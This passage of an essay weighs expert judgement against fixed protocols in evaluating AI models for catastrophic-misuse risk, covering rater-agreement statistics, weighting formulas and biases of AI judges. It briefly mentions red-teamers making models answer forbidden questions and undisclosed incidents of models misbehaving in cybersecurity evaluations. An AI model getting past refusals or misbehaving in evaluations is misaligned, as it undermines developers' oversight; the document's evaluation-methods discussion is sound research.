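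The nurses are the best case for expert judgement. A protocol can include only what people can put into words, and these nurses would have left out much of what they knew if a hospital had simply asked them for a checklist. A red-teamer who has spent hundreds of hours with AI models may also notice things she could not turn into a rubric.

However, the studies did not compare the nurses or the firefighters with a formula. Researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by asking their colleagues, and judge performance against the best practitioners. A clinician can be much better than a novice and still be worse than an equation. Once Crandall had the nurses' signs in writing, she and another colleague used them to train new nurses, so a hospital could presumably have put them in a checklist too.

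*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook on research comparing expert judgement with formulas, suggests that experts may be about as accurate as a person can be with limited time and information, even if a formula is more accurate. That is a good reason to trust a fire commander, who has to decide quickly, but a developer usually has weeks to evaluate a model.

### When to trust intuition

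Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of intuition, had an early experience opposite to Klein's. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt sure he could predict how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to pin down their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment with signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and a chance to learn those signs through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Nurses and firefighters generally have both. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not, because there are few, if any,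 reliable signs to learn. People can develop skilled intuition even when luck affects the results, as poker players do when they learn which bets are good despite losing some of them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

The expert's confidence is not one of those conditions because, according to Kahneman and Klein, nothing about how an intuition feels shows whether it comes from skill. Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. They describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions usually came true.

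They also warn that someone can be an expert at one task but not at a closely related one. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

### Does an AI evaluator meet the conditions?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives an unusually full account of what experienced users noticed. It states that the subtler aspects of a model's character are "often difficult to capture in formal evaluations" and includes, for the first time, a 20-page section of staff impressions.

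Staff found the model more opinionated and less deferential than earlier ones, and some thought it was curt with the AI agents it delegated work to. Engineers could leave it to work on coding tasks for many hours, but those who worked with it step by step saw less benefit. Reliability engineers noticed that it often mistook correlation for causation. Anthropic describes these impressions as illustrative and does not count them as evidence for or against its formal evaluations. This is surprisingly strict, because the reliability engineers' complaint looks like evidence about the model's abilities.

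Character may also be easier to measure once somebody has noticed what to count. Staff reported that the model tended to end conversations too early. Anthropic also ran 200 conversations between two copies of the model, and 55 per cent of them ended with the copies repeating themselves about being unable to finish. The impressions section was an experiment, partly to make up for the lack of public access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, does not have one.

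The cues that evaluators learn from are only partly regular. Models from one developer have a lot in common, so experience with one helps in judging the next, but a new model can make old cues misleading. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview made far fewer of the obvious errors that people usually catch when they review AI-written code, but that its remaining mistakes could be subtler and take longer to check. A reviewer who had learned to spot the old errors might have thought the code was safer than it was.

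Whether evaluators get good feedback depends on what they are judging. An engineer who thinks a model has written faulty code can often run it and find out within minutes. A red-teamer who thinks a model could help a terrorist will probably never know whether she is right. If she raises the alarm and no attack follows, the new safeguards may have prevented one, or the model may never have been dangerous. If she clears the model, the lack of an attack may only mean that nobody has tried to misuse it yet. She does get plenty of feedback on whether she can make a model answer forbidden questions, and her success at that could make her overconfident in her judgements of how dangerous models are.

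Some feedback does arrive, but it is late and hard to interpret. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents were a reason to be less confident in the earlier estimate, but they could not establish the right one.

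Expertise from another field may not carry over either. For the Mythos Preview card, a clinical psychiatrist spent about 20 hours in sessions with an early version of the model and identified its main concerns as loneliness and discontinuity, uncertainty about its identity and a compulsion to earn its worth. The psychiatrist then wrote a test of 475 prompts, and another AI model scored the answers with a clinical rubric. Mythos Preview gave psychologically defensive answers 2 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for Claude Opus 4. The test covered eight kinds of defensiveness, such as denial and rationalisation, but did not directly measure the concerns from the sessions. The psychiatrist may well have noticed something the test didn't measure, but psychiatrists learn their cues from human patients, and nobody has shown that those cues mean the same thing in a language model. Anthropic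 calls the assessments exploratory.

Evaluators of catastrophic misuse therefore do not meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting expert judgement. This does not favour the protocol, which fails their demanding conditions for formulas too. A formula needs a measurable outcome and stable conditions, which this kind of evaluation lacks. It also needs the right variables, a body of similar cases and benefits that justify its cost. A developer can afford the test but has few comparable models to learn from. Kahneman and Klein also want people to monitor any formula that replaces human judgement, and they warn that people become less vigilant once they rely on one.

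## The case for combining the two under fixed rules

Neither AI tests nor red-teamers have a track record that justifies relying on them alone to judge the risk of catastrophic misuse. A developer with a test score of 62 and a red-teamer's rating of 78 could therefore combine the two. If the test and the red-teamer make different mistakes, some will cancel out, and the combined score will tend to be closer to the truth than either one.

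Developers already combine standardised protocols with expert judgement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of emerging practice, describes developers running structured tests and then interpreting the results through "analysis combining expert judgment and broader context". People who want fixed rules also want the developer to decide before testing when experts will give their judgement, what form it will take and how far it can change the result, so that nobody can choose its weight afterwards to get the answer they want.

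### Structured professional judgement

Psychologists who assess violence risk have long used a compromise called structured professional judgement, in which the items are fixed but the clinician makes the final rating. The HCR-20 is one example. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* describes the usual steps. The assessor collects background information and rates each item on the list, typically 0 if it is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if present. Written definitions help different assessors give the same ratings. The assessor can also add facts that are not on the list. She then writes a formulation, which explains how these factors could combine to produce violence, and rates the person as low, moderate or high risk without being bound by the total score.

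Chevalier (2017), in *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk*, tested whether this freedom helps. Across 69 samples covering 10,871 people, she compared clinicians' final ratings with the plain sums of the items. She measured accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to offend had a higher rating than a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing gives .50 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The final ratings averaged .701 and the sums averaged .698. They differed significantly in only eight samples, and chance alone would produce about four.

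In 23 of the samples, Chevalier could put both the total and the clinician's rating into the same statistical model. Among people with the same total, those whose clinician had rated them one level higher had about twice the odds of offending. In her pooled figures, one level on the clinician's rating changed the odds roughly as much as eight points on the total. So the clinicians knew something that the total left out, but they also seem to have lost some of the information in it, and the gain and loss roughly balanced. This is a reason to keep both numbers instead of replacing the total with the clinician's rating, although an odds ratio does not show how much more accurate the joint predictions would be for new people.

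Results for sexual violence are less encouraging. Chevalier cites a review in which clinicians' final ratings on one instrument separated reoffenders from others by .46 standard deviations, while the sum of the same items separated them by .66.

Much of the other evidence on these instruments has little bearing on the clinician's final judgement. Nathan, in *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, reports that 92 per cent of 191 studies of the instrument's second version relied on added-up item scores. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, found an AUC of .69 for both the HCR-20 and the purely statistical Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, but this may largely be a comparison of two added-up scores. They also judged 49 of the 50 studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias.

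The fixed list itself has better support. In a meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 judgements, Viljoen and Goossens found that the total scores on such instruments predicted offending better than unstructured judgement did.

*Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, September 2026) describes a similar method for AI, in which experts write the criteria and set their weights before testing starts. In the paper's example, a public health chatbot answers questions during a measles outbreak, and one criterion is that it must ask about a patient's vaccination status if this is unknown. An epidemiologist marks each criterion as pass, fail or "cannot be determined", and the software does not accept a pass or a fail without evidence. The epidemiologist also judges whether the evidence was sufficient and the criterion appropriate. The example is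 hypothetical, so it shows how the method would work but not whether its conclusions are more accurate.

### Separate scores first, overall judgement last

Kahneman and two researchers on business decisions, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, developed another design for company boards and investors. In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, they call it the mediating assessments protocol. The decision-makers first choose a handful of attributes that matter. They score each one separately, using only the evidence about that attribute, and each person forms a view of the score before the group discusses it. Nobody discusses the overall decision until all the scores are on display. The group then makes a holistic judgement, without a formula. The one exception to this order is a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud at a company the board wants to buy.

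An AI developer could use the same steps. A committee might score a model's knowledge of virology, then its ability to troubleshoot a failed experiment, then how easily users get past its refusals, and only then discuss whether the model exceeds the risk threshold.

The delay is meant to stop an early impression from influencing the other judgements. An investor who has just seen an impressive product demonstration may overrate the company's managers, and a red-teamer who has watched a model solve one very hard problem may overrate its planning ability. Kahneman and his co-authors also recommend scoring by comparison with known cases. An investment firm can ask whether a founder is as technically skilled as the best six it has met, which is less ambiguous than calling her "strong".

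Evidence for combining fixed rules with judgement comes from the Israeli army. In 1956, after seeing how poorly interviewers' overall impressions predicted recruits' success, Kahneman had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old impressions had. An intuitive rating was also useful if interviewers gave it after scoring the traits, and combining it with the average produced the best predictions.

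But this result supports something different from what the three recommend to boards. The army's best predictor combined two numbers, one of which was the interviewer's intuition. The three advise boards against fixed weights, partly because executives dislike them and partly because the attributes may interact. They support the version that ends in a free discussion with the experience of a venture capital firm, whose members thought it saved time and had led to several better investments. The three concede that "quantitative effects will take years to assess".

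### The expert's rating as one more input

The remaining design makes the expert's overall rating one of the formula's inputs. The expert rates the model from 0 to 100, ideally before she sees the test score, and the formula gives her rating a weight the developer has already fixed. Chevalier's joint models and the army's combined predictor both used this approach.

Danish hospitals have tested a combination of fixed rules and expert judgement on a large scale. Nurses there use an early warning score, which converts measurements such as pulse and breathing rate into points that determine how closely to monitor a patient. *Adjusting Early Warning Score by clinical assessment* (Nielsen, Schultz and colleagues, 2020) describes a planned trial of a new score that nurses could adjust based on their clinical assessment. According to the trial's registry entry, *Individual Early Warning Score I-EWS*,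 the researchers expected no more deaths and fewer unnecessary measurements in the eight participating hospitals. Deaths within 30 days were no worse with the adjusted score, though the researchers advised caution with surgical patients. Nurses still scored each patient almost as often, 3.10 times a day compared with 3.14 before.

### How much weight each figure should get

Suppose neither the test nor the specialist tends to be too high or too low on average. The test's errors have a standard deviation of 10, and the specialist's have a standard deviation of 15. Call these *s* and *t*. As before, the combined estimate is 62 + 16*w*, where *w* is the specialist's weight. When the two sets of errors are independent, the error variance of that estimate (the square of its standard deviation) is

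(1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²*t*²

and it is smallest when

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²).

Each figure should get a weight inversely proportional to its error variance. Statisticians use the same principle to give precise studies more weight in a meta-analysis, as Ogonah and colleagues did.

Here *w*, the weight on the specialist's estimate, is 100/325, or 0.31. The test's weight is 0.69, and the combined estimate is 66.9. Its errors have a standard deviation of about 8.3, compared with 10 for the test alone, so the developer gains from using the specialist's estimate even though she is less accurate than the test. The 16-point disagreement is not a sign that something has gone wrong, because with errors of this size the gap between the two figures has a standard deviation of 18.

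The errors may not be independent, because the specialist may have read the same transcripts that the test scored. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the best weight for her rating becomes

*w* = (*s*² − *rst*) / (*s*² + *t*² − 2*rst*).

With a correlation of 0.5, *w* falls to 0.14 and the estimate to 64.3. The standard deviation of the combined error is then 9.8, hardly better than the test alone. At a correlation of two thirds, her rating gets no weight, so there is good reason to ask for it before showing her the score.

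These formulas also assume that neither figure is biased. If the developer knows that the test score is 8 points too low, perhaps because the model refused some questions, it should correct the 62 to 70 before combining the figures. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate is then about 72.5, which is over the threshold.

### How costs change the decision

A combined estimate of 66.9 is below 70, but to decide whether to add safeguards, the developer also needs the probability that the true level is 70 or more. We can calculate this by assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that the developer considered every level equally likely before seeing either figure (a flat prior). The threshold is 3.1 points, or 0.37 standard deviations, above the estimate, so the probability is about 36 per cent.

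If missing a danger is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the rule from the first section sets the cutoff at 10 per cent, so the developer should add the safeguards.

| Assumptions | Test's weight | Estimate | Chance of 70 or more | Safeguards worthwhile if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 1 | 62 | 21% | 3.7 false alarms |
| Independent errors | 0.69 | 66.9 | 36% | 1.8 false alarms |
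| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.86 | 64.3 | 28% | 2.6 false alarms |
| Test reads 8 points low, independent errors | 0.69 | 72.5 | 62% | 0.6 false alarms |

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards on every row, including the one that leaves out the specialist. With independent errors and an unbiased test, her opinion changes the decision only if a miss is between about 1.8 and 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Deciding explicitly how much worse a miss is may therefore matter more than settling whose figure should prevail.

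Acting at 10 per cent has the same effect as lowering the cutoff for the combined estimate from 70 to about 59. That would be too cautious if the cutoff of 70 already included a margin for error.

The flat prior also affects the result. Suppose that similar models have averaged 50 on this scale, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the developer has no reason to think this one is unusual. Using this as the prior lowers the combined estimate to 60 and the chance of 70 or more to about 6 per cent, too low to justify the safeguards at nine to one. But when each generation of models is much more capable than the last, the average score of old models is a poor guide to a new one.

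### Letting experts raise a rating but not lower it

A developer that worries mostly about misses could instead use a one-way rule, which lets experts raise a risk rating but never lower it.

California's child protection workers follow a rule like this when they use SDM, a system for assessing families. The worker scores a fixed list of items, and the total places the family at low, moderate, high or very high risk. If she thinks the level is too low, she can raise it by one step, with written reasons and a supervisor's approval, but she cannot lower it. The agency has also chosen four conditions that raise the level straight to very high. The highest resulting level stands. This can change what happens to a family, because when a family is safe, the guidelines recommend closing the case at moderate risk, but offering services or opening a case at high risk.

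The restriction eases when the worker reassesses the family. SDM then lets her move the level one step in either direction, on the grounds that she knows the family well after at least six months. An AI developer could likewise give more freedom to a specialist who has worked with a model for months than to one who has spent an afternoon with it.

One-way rules cause more false alarms. *Use of prehospital early warning scores to predict short-term mortality*, a systematic review, includes a 2012 study of ambulance staff. Using their judgement alone, the staff identified 62 per cent of critically ill patients and correctly cleared 94 per cent of the others. When a warning score was added, they caught more of the critically ill but also wrongly flagged more of the others.

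The same thing happens with the test and the specialist. If a model's true level is 60, and their errors are independent with the same standard deviations as before, the test alone will wrongly put the model at 70 or above 16 per cent of the time. If either the test or the specialist can trigger the safeguards, the false alarm rate rises to 37 per cent, but the chance of missing a model whose true level is 80 falls from 16 per cent to 4 per cent. If the test or any one of three equally accurate specialists can trigger them, and the specialists' errors are also independent, the false alarm rate for the first model reaches 65 per cent.

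A weighted average achieves the same 4 per cent miss rate as the one-way rule, with fewer false alarms. If the developer gave the figures weights of 0.69 and 0.31 and added safeguards at about 65.4 instead of 70, it would raise a false alarm for the model at 60 only 26 per cent of the time. The one-way rule does worse because it ignores how far the other figure is below the line, so a specialist's 78 has the same effect whether the test gave 62 or 20. The one-way rule's main advantages are that nobody has to estimate how large anyone's errors are, and that a company eager to release a model cannot use a friendly expert to lower the rating.

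### Objections from both sides

Strict defenders of formulas think any compromise spoils a good method. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, quote the psychologist Vernon Quinsey and his colleagues, who wrote in 1998 that actuarial methods were "too good and clinical judgment too poor" to risk contaminating the first with the second. Evidence on overrides gives them some support. In *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025), the AUC fell from .674 to .593 after assessors changed the ratings. But those assessors were free to replace the result, whereas a fixed weight of 0.31 limits how much harm a bad opinion can do. Chevalier's joint models also suggest that clinicians' ratings contain some information the formula lacks.

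The objection is stronger against structured professional judgement and the mediating assessments protocol, because both end with people combining the evidence in their heads. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* notes that critics have attacked this informal last step. Two clinicians can agree on every item and still give different final ratings.

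Putting the expert's rating into a formula avoids that problem but gives her a reason to exaggerate. A specialist who knows that the test score was 62 and that her own weight is 0.31 can work out that a rating of 88 would bring the combined estimate up to 70. If she believes the right rating is 78 but is worried about the release, she may be tempted to write 88. Collecting her rating before she sees the test score makes this harder, though she can still guess the score.

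Defenders of expert judgement can reply that the formula works badly in the cases that best support their view. In the earlier example of the offline database, it would be absurd to give the specialist 0.31 of the weight and the broken test 0.69. The developer should repair the test and run it again. Any combining rule therefore needs an exception for such cases, and someone has to decide when the exception applies.

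They can also object to adding up separate scores. A model might do very well on four steps of making a weapon and fail completely at an essential fifth. Its average would look alarming, although it could not help anyone finish the weapon. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony partly answer this by telling decision-makers to assess decisive attributes first, but that only works if people know beforehand which ones are decisive.

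Both sides can question the standard deviations of 10 and 15. A developer can rerun the test and have the specialist rate the same transcripts twice, but this measures only how consistent each is. The developer would need to know the true level to measure their full errors. It could instead weight experts by their accuracy on questions with known answers, if those questions were similar enough to the real one. The combined estimate would be exactly 70 if the specialist's errors had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 15, and 63.6 if it were 30.

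Dawes would use equal weights here, which also gives exactly 70. Equal weights work well for ranking many applicants, but the result for a single model close to a threshold depends more on the weights. A decision based on the relative harm of each type of error is less sensitive to them. With independent errors and a flat prior, the chance that the model is at 70 or above is about 50 per cent if the specialist's standard deviation is 10 and about 25 per cent if it is 30. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should add the safeguards in both cases.

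## How much agreement between evaluators proves

A developer can't easily measure how accurate a test or a specialist is about a dangerous model, but it can check whether two evaluators agree. One argument for protocols relies on this agreement. Two laboratories that give a model the same exam should get nearly the same score, while two specialists who question it for a week may score it 62 and 78. At least one specialist must be wrong, the argument goes, so the developer should trust the exam.

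The argument is mostly right to assume that protocols make evaluators agree more, but it also assumes that evaluators who agree more are closer to the truth, which is often false.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters label the same 100 model outputs as safe or unsafe. They both call 85 safe and 5 unsafe. They disagree on the other 10, and each rater calls 5 of those unsafe. Their percentage agreement is 90%.

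That sounds high, but each rater called 90 outputs safe. Two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would both say "safe" 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "unsafe" 1 per cent of the time, so they would agree on 82 per cent of the outputs without reading any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the formula as

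*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

Kappa falls when one category is rare, even if the raters agree just as often:

| Both say safe | Both say unsafe | Split evenly | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
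| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 90% | 62.5% | 0.73 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

If almost every output is safe, two raters who call almost everything safe will nearly always agree, whether or not they spot the unsafe ones. Their agreement therefore has little room to exceed chance. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a real example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, 52 of them yes and one no. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18. If the 53 agreements had been 27 yes and 26 no, it would have been 0.77.

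Some statisticians think kappa is too low in such cases, a problem that *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls Cohen's kappa paradox. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that two raters may call most outputs safe because they correctly see that most are, and that kappa doesn't account for this expertise. But a safety evaluator should still take the 0.44 seriously, because of the 15 outputs that at least one rater called unsafe, both raters called only 5 unsafe.

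Percentage agreement can therefore make AI evaluations look more reliable than they are. Norman and colleagues tested how well 21 AI models judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and found that 85 per cent agreement with human experts corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. The percentage leaves out ties, which widens the gap between the two figures. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), three experts agreed with an automated judge on an average of 80.1 per cent of ratings. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have agreed by chance.

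For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs. An ICC of 0.49 means that 49 per cent of the variation comes from the outputs and the rest from differences between raters and other inconsistency. Krippendorff's alpha, another common statistic, corrects for chance as kappa does but allows any number of raters.

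All of these depend on what people are rating. If the outputs are equally good, the ICC will be close to zero however careful the raters are, because there are no differences for them to detect. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that an AI judge that got 4.72 per cent of its verdicts wrong could score anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68 on a related reliability coefficient, depending only on how much the answers varied. A developer therefore can't show that its protocol is more reliable than its experts by comparing coefficients from two different sets of outputs.

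### Protocols usually raise agreement

People who write their own scoring rules can reach very different scores. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) describes a case where experts with different rubrics gave scores ranging from 0 to 100 per cent. AI judges have the same problem. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading models grade writing. When each model wrote its own rubric, their scores correlated at only about 0.24. Giving them the same five headings, such as "style" and "structure", with no further explanation, restored 62 per cent of the total agreement.

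Splitting a broad question into small ones also improves agreement. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an automated grader of AI health assistants had an ICC of 0.291 with a panel of six experts when it applied general principles. A version that broke the criteria into yes-or-no checks reached 0.876. This is some of the best evidence for protocols, because it measures the grader's agreement with independent experts, not just with copies of itself.

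A developer may learn very little from an evaluation if the evaluators don't agree enough. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) tested whether extra instructions improved AI-written research. The instructions raised the experts' average rating by 0.39 points, but the two experts' ratings differed by an average of 0.67 points. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) was −0.15, which can happen in a small sample when ratings vary less between outputs than between raters.

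### Why reliability limits validity

If each rating is a model's true level plus a random error, and the reliability is 0.49, then 49 per cent of the variation in ratings comes from the true levels. The correlation between a single rating and the true level is then the square root of 0.49, or 0.70. No rater with that reliability can do better, because the rest of the variation in her ratings is random.

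Averaging raises this ceiling. With four raters whose errors are independent, the error variance falls to a quarter of what it was, from 51 to 12.75, while the part that comes from the true levels stays at 49. The average has a reliability of 49/61.75, or 0.79, and the ceiling rises to about 0.89. In general, if one rater's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

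So if evaluators hardly agree, a developer shouldn't rely on any one of them. But agreement only sets an upper limit on how closely their scores can track what the developer wants to know. Suppose an exam has a reliability of 0.95 but measures textbook knowledge, which correlates at 0.5 with the ability to guide a real experiment. The exam score then correlates at only 0.49 with that ability. Suppose also that a specialist's ratings have a reliability of 0.49, but the specialist's underlying opinion correlates at 0.8 with the same ability. Those ratings correlate with it at 0.56, and the average of four such specialists' ratings correlates at 0.71. The less reliable method is better because it measures something closer to what the developer wants to know.

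Goldberg's 29 psychologists followed this pattern. The average of their ratings must have been far more reliable than one psychologist's ratings, but averaging only raised the correlation with the patients' diagnoses from .28 to .35, so most of their agreement was about something other than the diagnosis.

Averaging also helps less when raters make the same mistakes. If the four raters' errors correlate at 0.5, the ceiling rises only to 0.78, and even a thousand raters would not get it much past 0.81. The shared errors would raise the correlation between these raters' scores to about 0.75, so anyone who checked their agreement would overestimate each rater's accuracy.

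AI judges seem to have this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different judges made errors in the same places. In five of the cases where one judge was confident but wrong, all five judges gave the answer the highest level for coherence, one level above the human label. Combining varied judges into a jury did not help, possibly because their errors were correlated. A developer that has four models grade a biology answer may therefore get much less evidence than four independent opinions would provide.

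### Less noise, same bias

In their book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein divide error into bias and noise. Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter of judgements around their own average. If an error's cost grows with its square, the two add up simply:

average squared error = bias² + noise².

Suppose specialists' ratings of a model are unbiased but have a standard deviation of 15 points, so their average squared error is 225. A test's scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points between runs, but they average 8 points too low because the model refuses some questions. The test's average squared error is 64 + 9, or 73, which is much lower than one specialist's, though averaging the ratings of four independent specialists would reduce their error to about 56. If the test's scores averaged 16 points too low, its average squared error would be 265,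 higher than a single specialist's.

If five laboratories ran that last test, their scores would be within a few points of each other, but all about 16 points too low. Evaluators who looked only at agreement would pick this test, and some of them would miss a dangerous model every time, because bias, unlike noise, doesn't vary from one run to the next.

The developer could add 16 points if it knew about the bias, but rerunning the test won't reveal it. Norman and colleagues found two AI judges that gave almost the same verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability above 0.95. Swapping the order of the answers showed that both judges favoured answers based on whether they came first or second. One of them chose the answer in its favoured position about 69 per cent of the time.

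A rubric can also shift all the evaluators' grades in the same direction. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had AI models grade how serious it would be to leave particular facts out of a patient's notes. Kappa was 0.177 between two models without a written rubric and 0.662 between two models with one, but the second pair were different models grading a different set of facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. Both sets of grades made with the rubric were more severe than those made without it. The rubric may have introduced a bias or corrected one, and we can't tell which from the higher kappa. Two clinicians gave exactly the rubric's grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away, but one tended to be more severe and the other more lenient.

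The most direct test is Han and Kim's *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026). They had five AI judges grade news summaries, found the parts of the rubric on which the judges disagreed most, and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite those parts more clearly. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change, and the best estimate was a tiny fall. On medical conversations and chat responses, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set.

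Song and colleagues give an example of what such judges may be agreeing about. An AI model wrote an investor pitch for a company offering paid school tutoring in China. The judges gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its confident projections, but none mentioned that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. When the researchers made them recall relevant knowledge before scoring, one judge cut its score from 9.3 to 6.5, another stayed at 9.9, and a third gave 3.7. The judges now agreed much less, but two of the three scores were more accurate.

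### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four AI models to invented messages about mental health, including some about suicide. The psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. They worked from written descriptions of every level, practised together for 90 minutes, and did not know which model had written which response.

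The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities and was 0.269 for all the ratings together. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the overall ICC to 0.525, and by the formula above, reaching 0.80 would take 11 psychiatrists. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about responses on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although mistakes about suicide are usually much more serious.

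The disagreement was mostly in one direction. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52 per cent of comparisons and a lower one in only 15 per cent. Purely random errors would have gone both ways about equally. The biggest gap, 1.69 points, was over whether a response made the AI's limits clear. On this, C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

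In interviews afterwards, psychiatrist C explained that a response earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such differences come from coherent clinical philosophies rather than measurement error. They object to averaging the scores because a 4 and a 2 average to 3, which is neither psychiatrist's view.

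The evidence is strong for that one quality and weaker for the rest. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so we don't know how consistent their ratings would be from week to week. They also explained their reasoning only after they had finished, and people can give clear reasons afterwards for judgements that were less clear when they made them. With three raters, one strict rater can change the results a lot.

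The study is also a problem for supporters of protocols, because the psychiatrists were following one. It specified what to rate and described each level, but A and C could still apply different standards. With a more specific rubric, they could check whether each response discloses that it comes from an AI, and they would presumably agree on that almost every time. The developer could set one policy for all 360 responses on whether they should disclose this. Agreement would then rise sharply, but it wouldn't show which responses help patients.

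### When disagreement is a mistake

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would count the gap between A and C as noise, however principled each of them was. They call a constant difference in severity between judges level noise. Pattern noise arises when judges react differently to particular cases, and occasion noise when the same judge varies from one day to the next. Treating the gap as noise makes sense for a developer, since a model's safety rating shouldn't depend on which psychiatrist was free that week. But to remove the noise, the developer has to choose a standard, and it can't use agreement statistics to determine whether A's or C's is better.

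Other disagreements come from missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether an AI's response to a medical conversation met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Because they passed 77 per cent of responses overall, this gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

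The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant context as when there was no uncertainty. They were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Some physicians may have been imagining different patients, which can be fixed in the next version by adding the patient's age or medication. This might reduce disagreement only slightly, since missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

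Level noise, the differences in severity between physicians, accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8 per cent, and neither explained the remaining 81.8 per cent. Level noise may have been low partly because a yes-or-no question about a specific criterion gives a strict physician less room to be severe than a 1-to-5 scale for empathy. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8 per cent as pattern and occasion noise, but it must also include real differences between good and bad responses, because their model has no separate term for the response.

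Raters can also misunderstand a rubric. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), people without specialist knowledge judged AI images of objects such as a guide cane, using criteria from the communities concerned. They sometimes interpreted the criteria differently from the rubric's designers, who knew visual details that they hadn't written down. This disagreement was error because the designers could point to a right answer. A developer can reduce this kind of error by writing a fuller rubric or hiring raters who already know what the criteria mean.

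### Automated judges built from expert reasoning

If experts can agree on explicit standards, an AI model could apply them to far more outputs than the experts have time to read. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues tried this with AI-written answers about the news in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026). All five are affiliated with Forum AI, which is developing the method for use in other fields, so they have an interest in its success.

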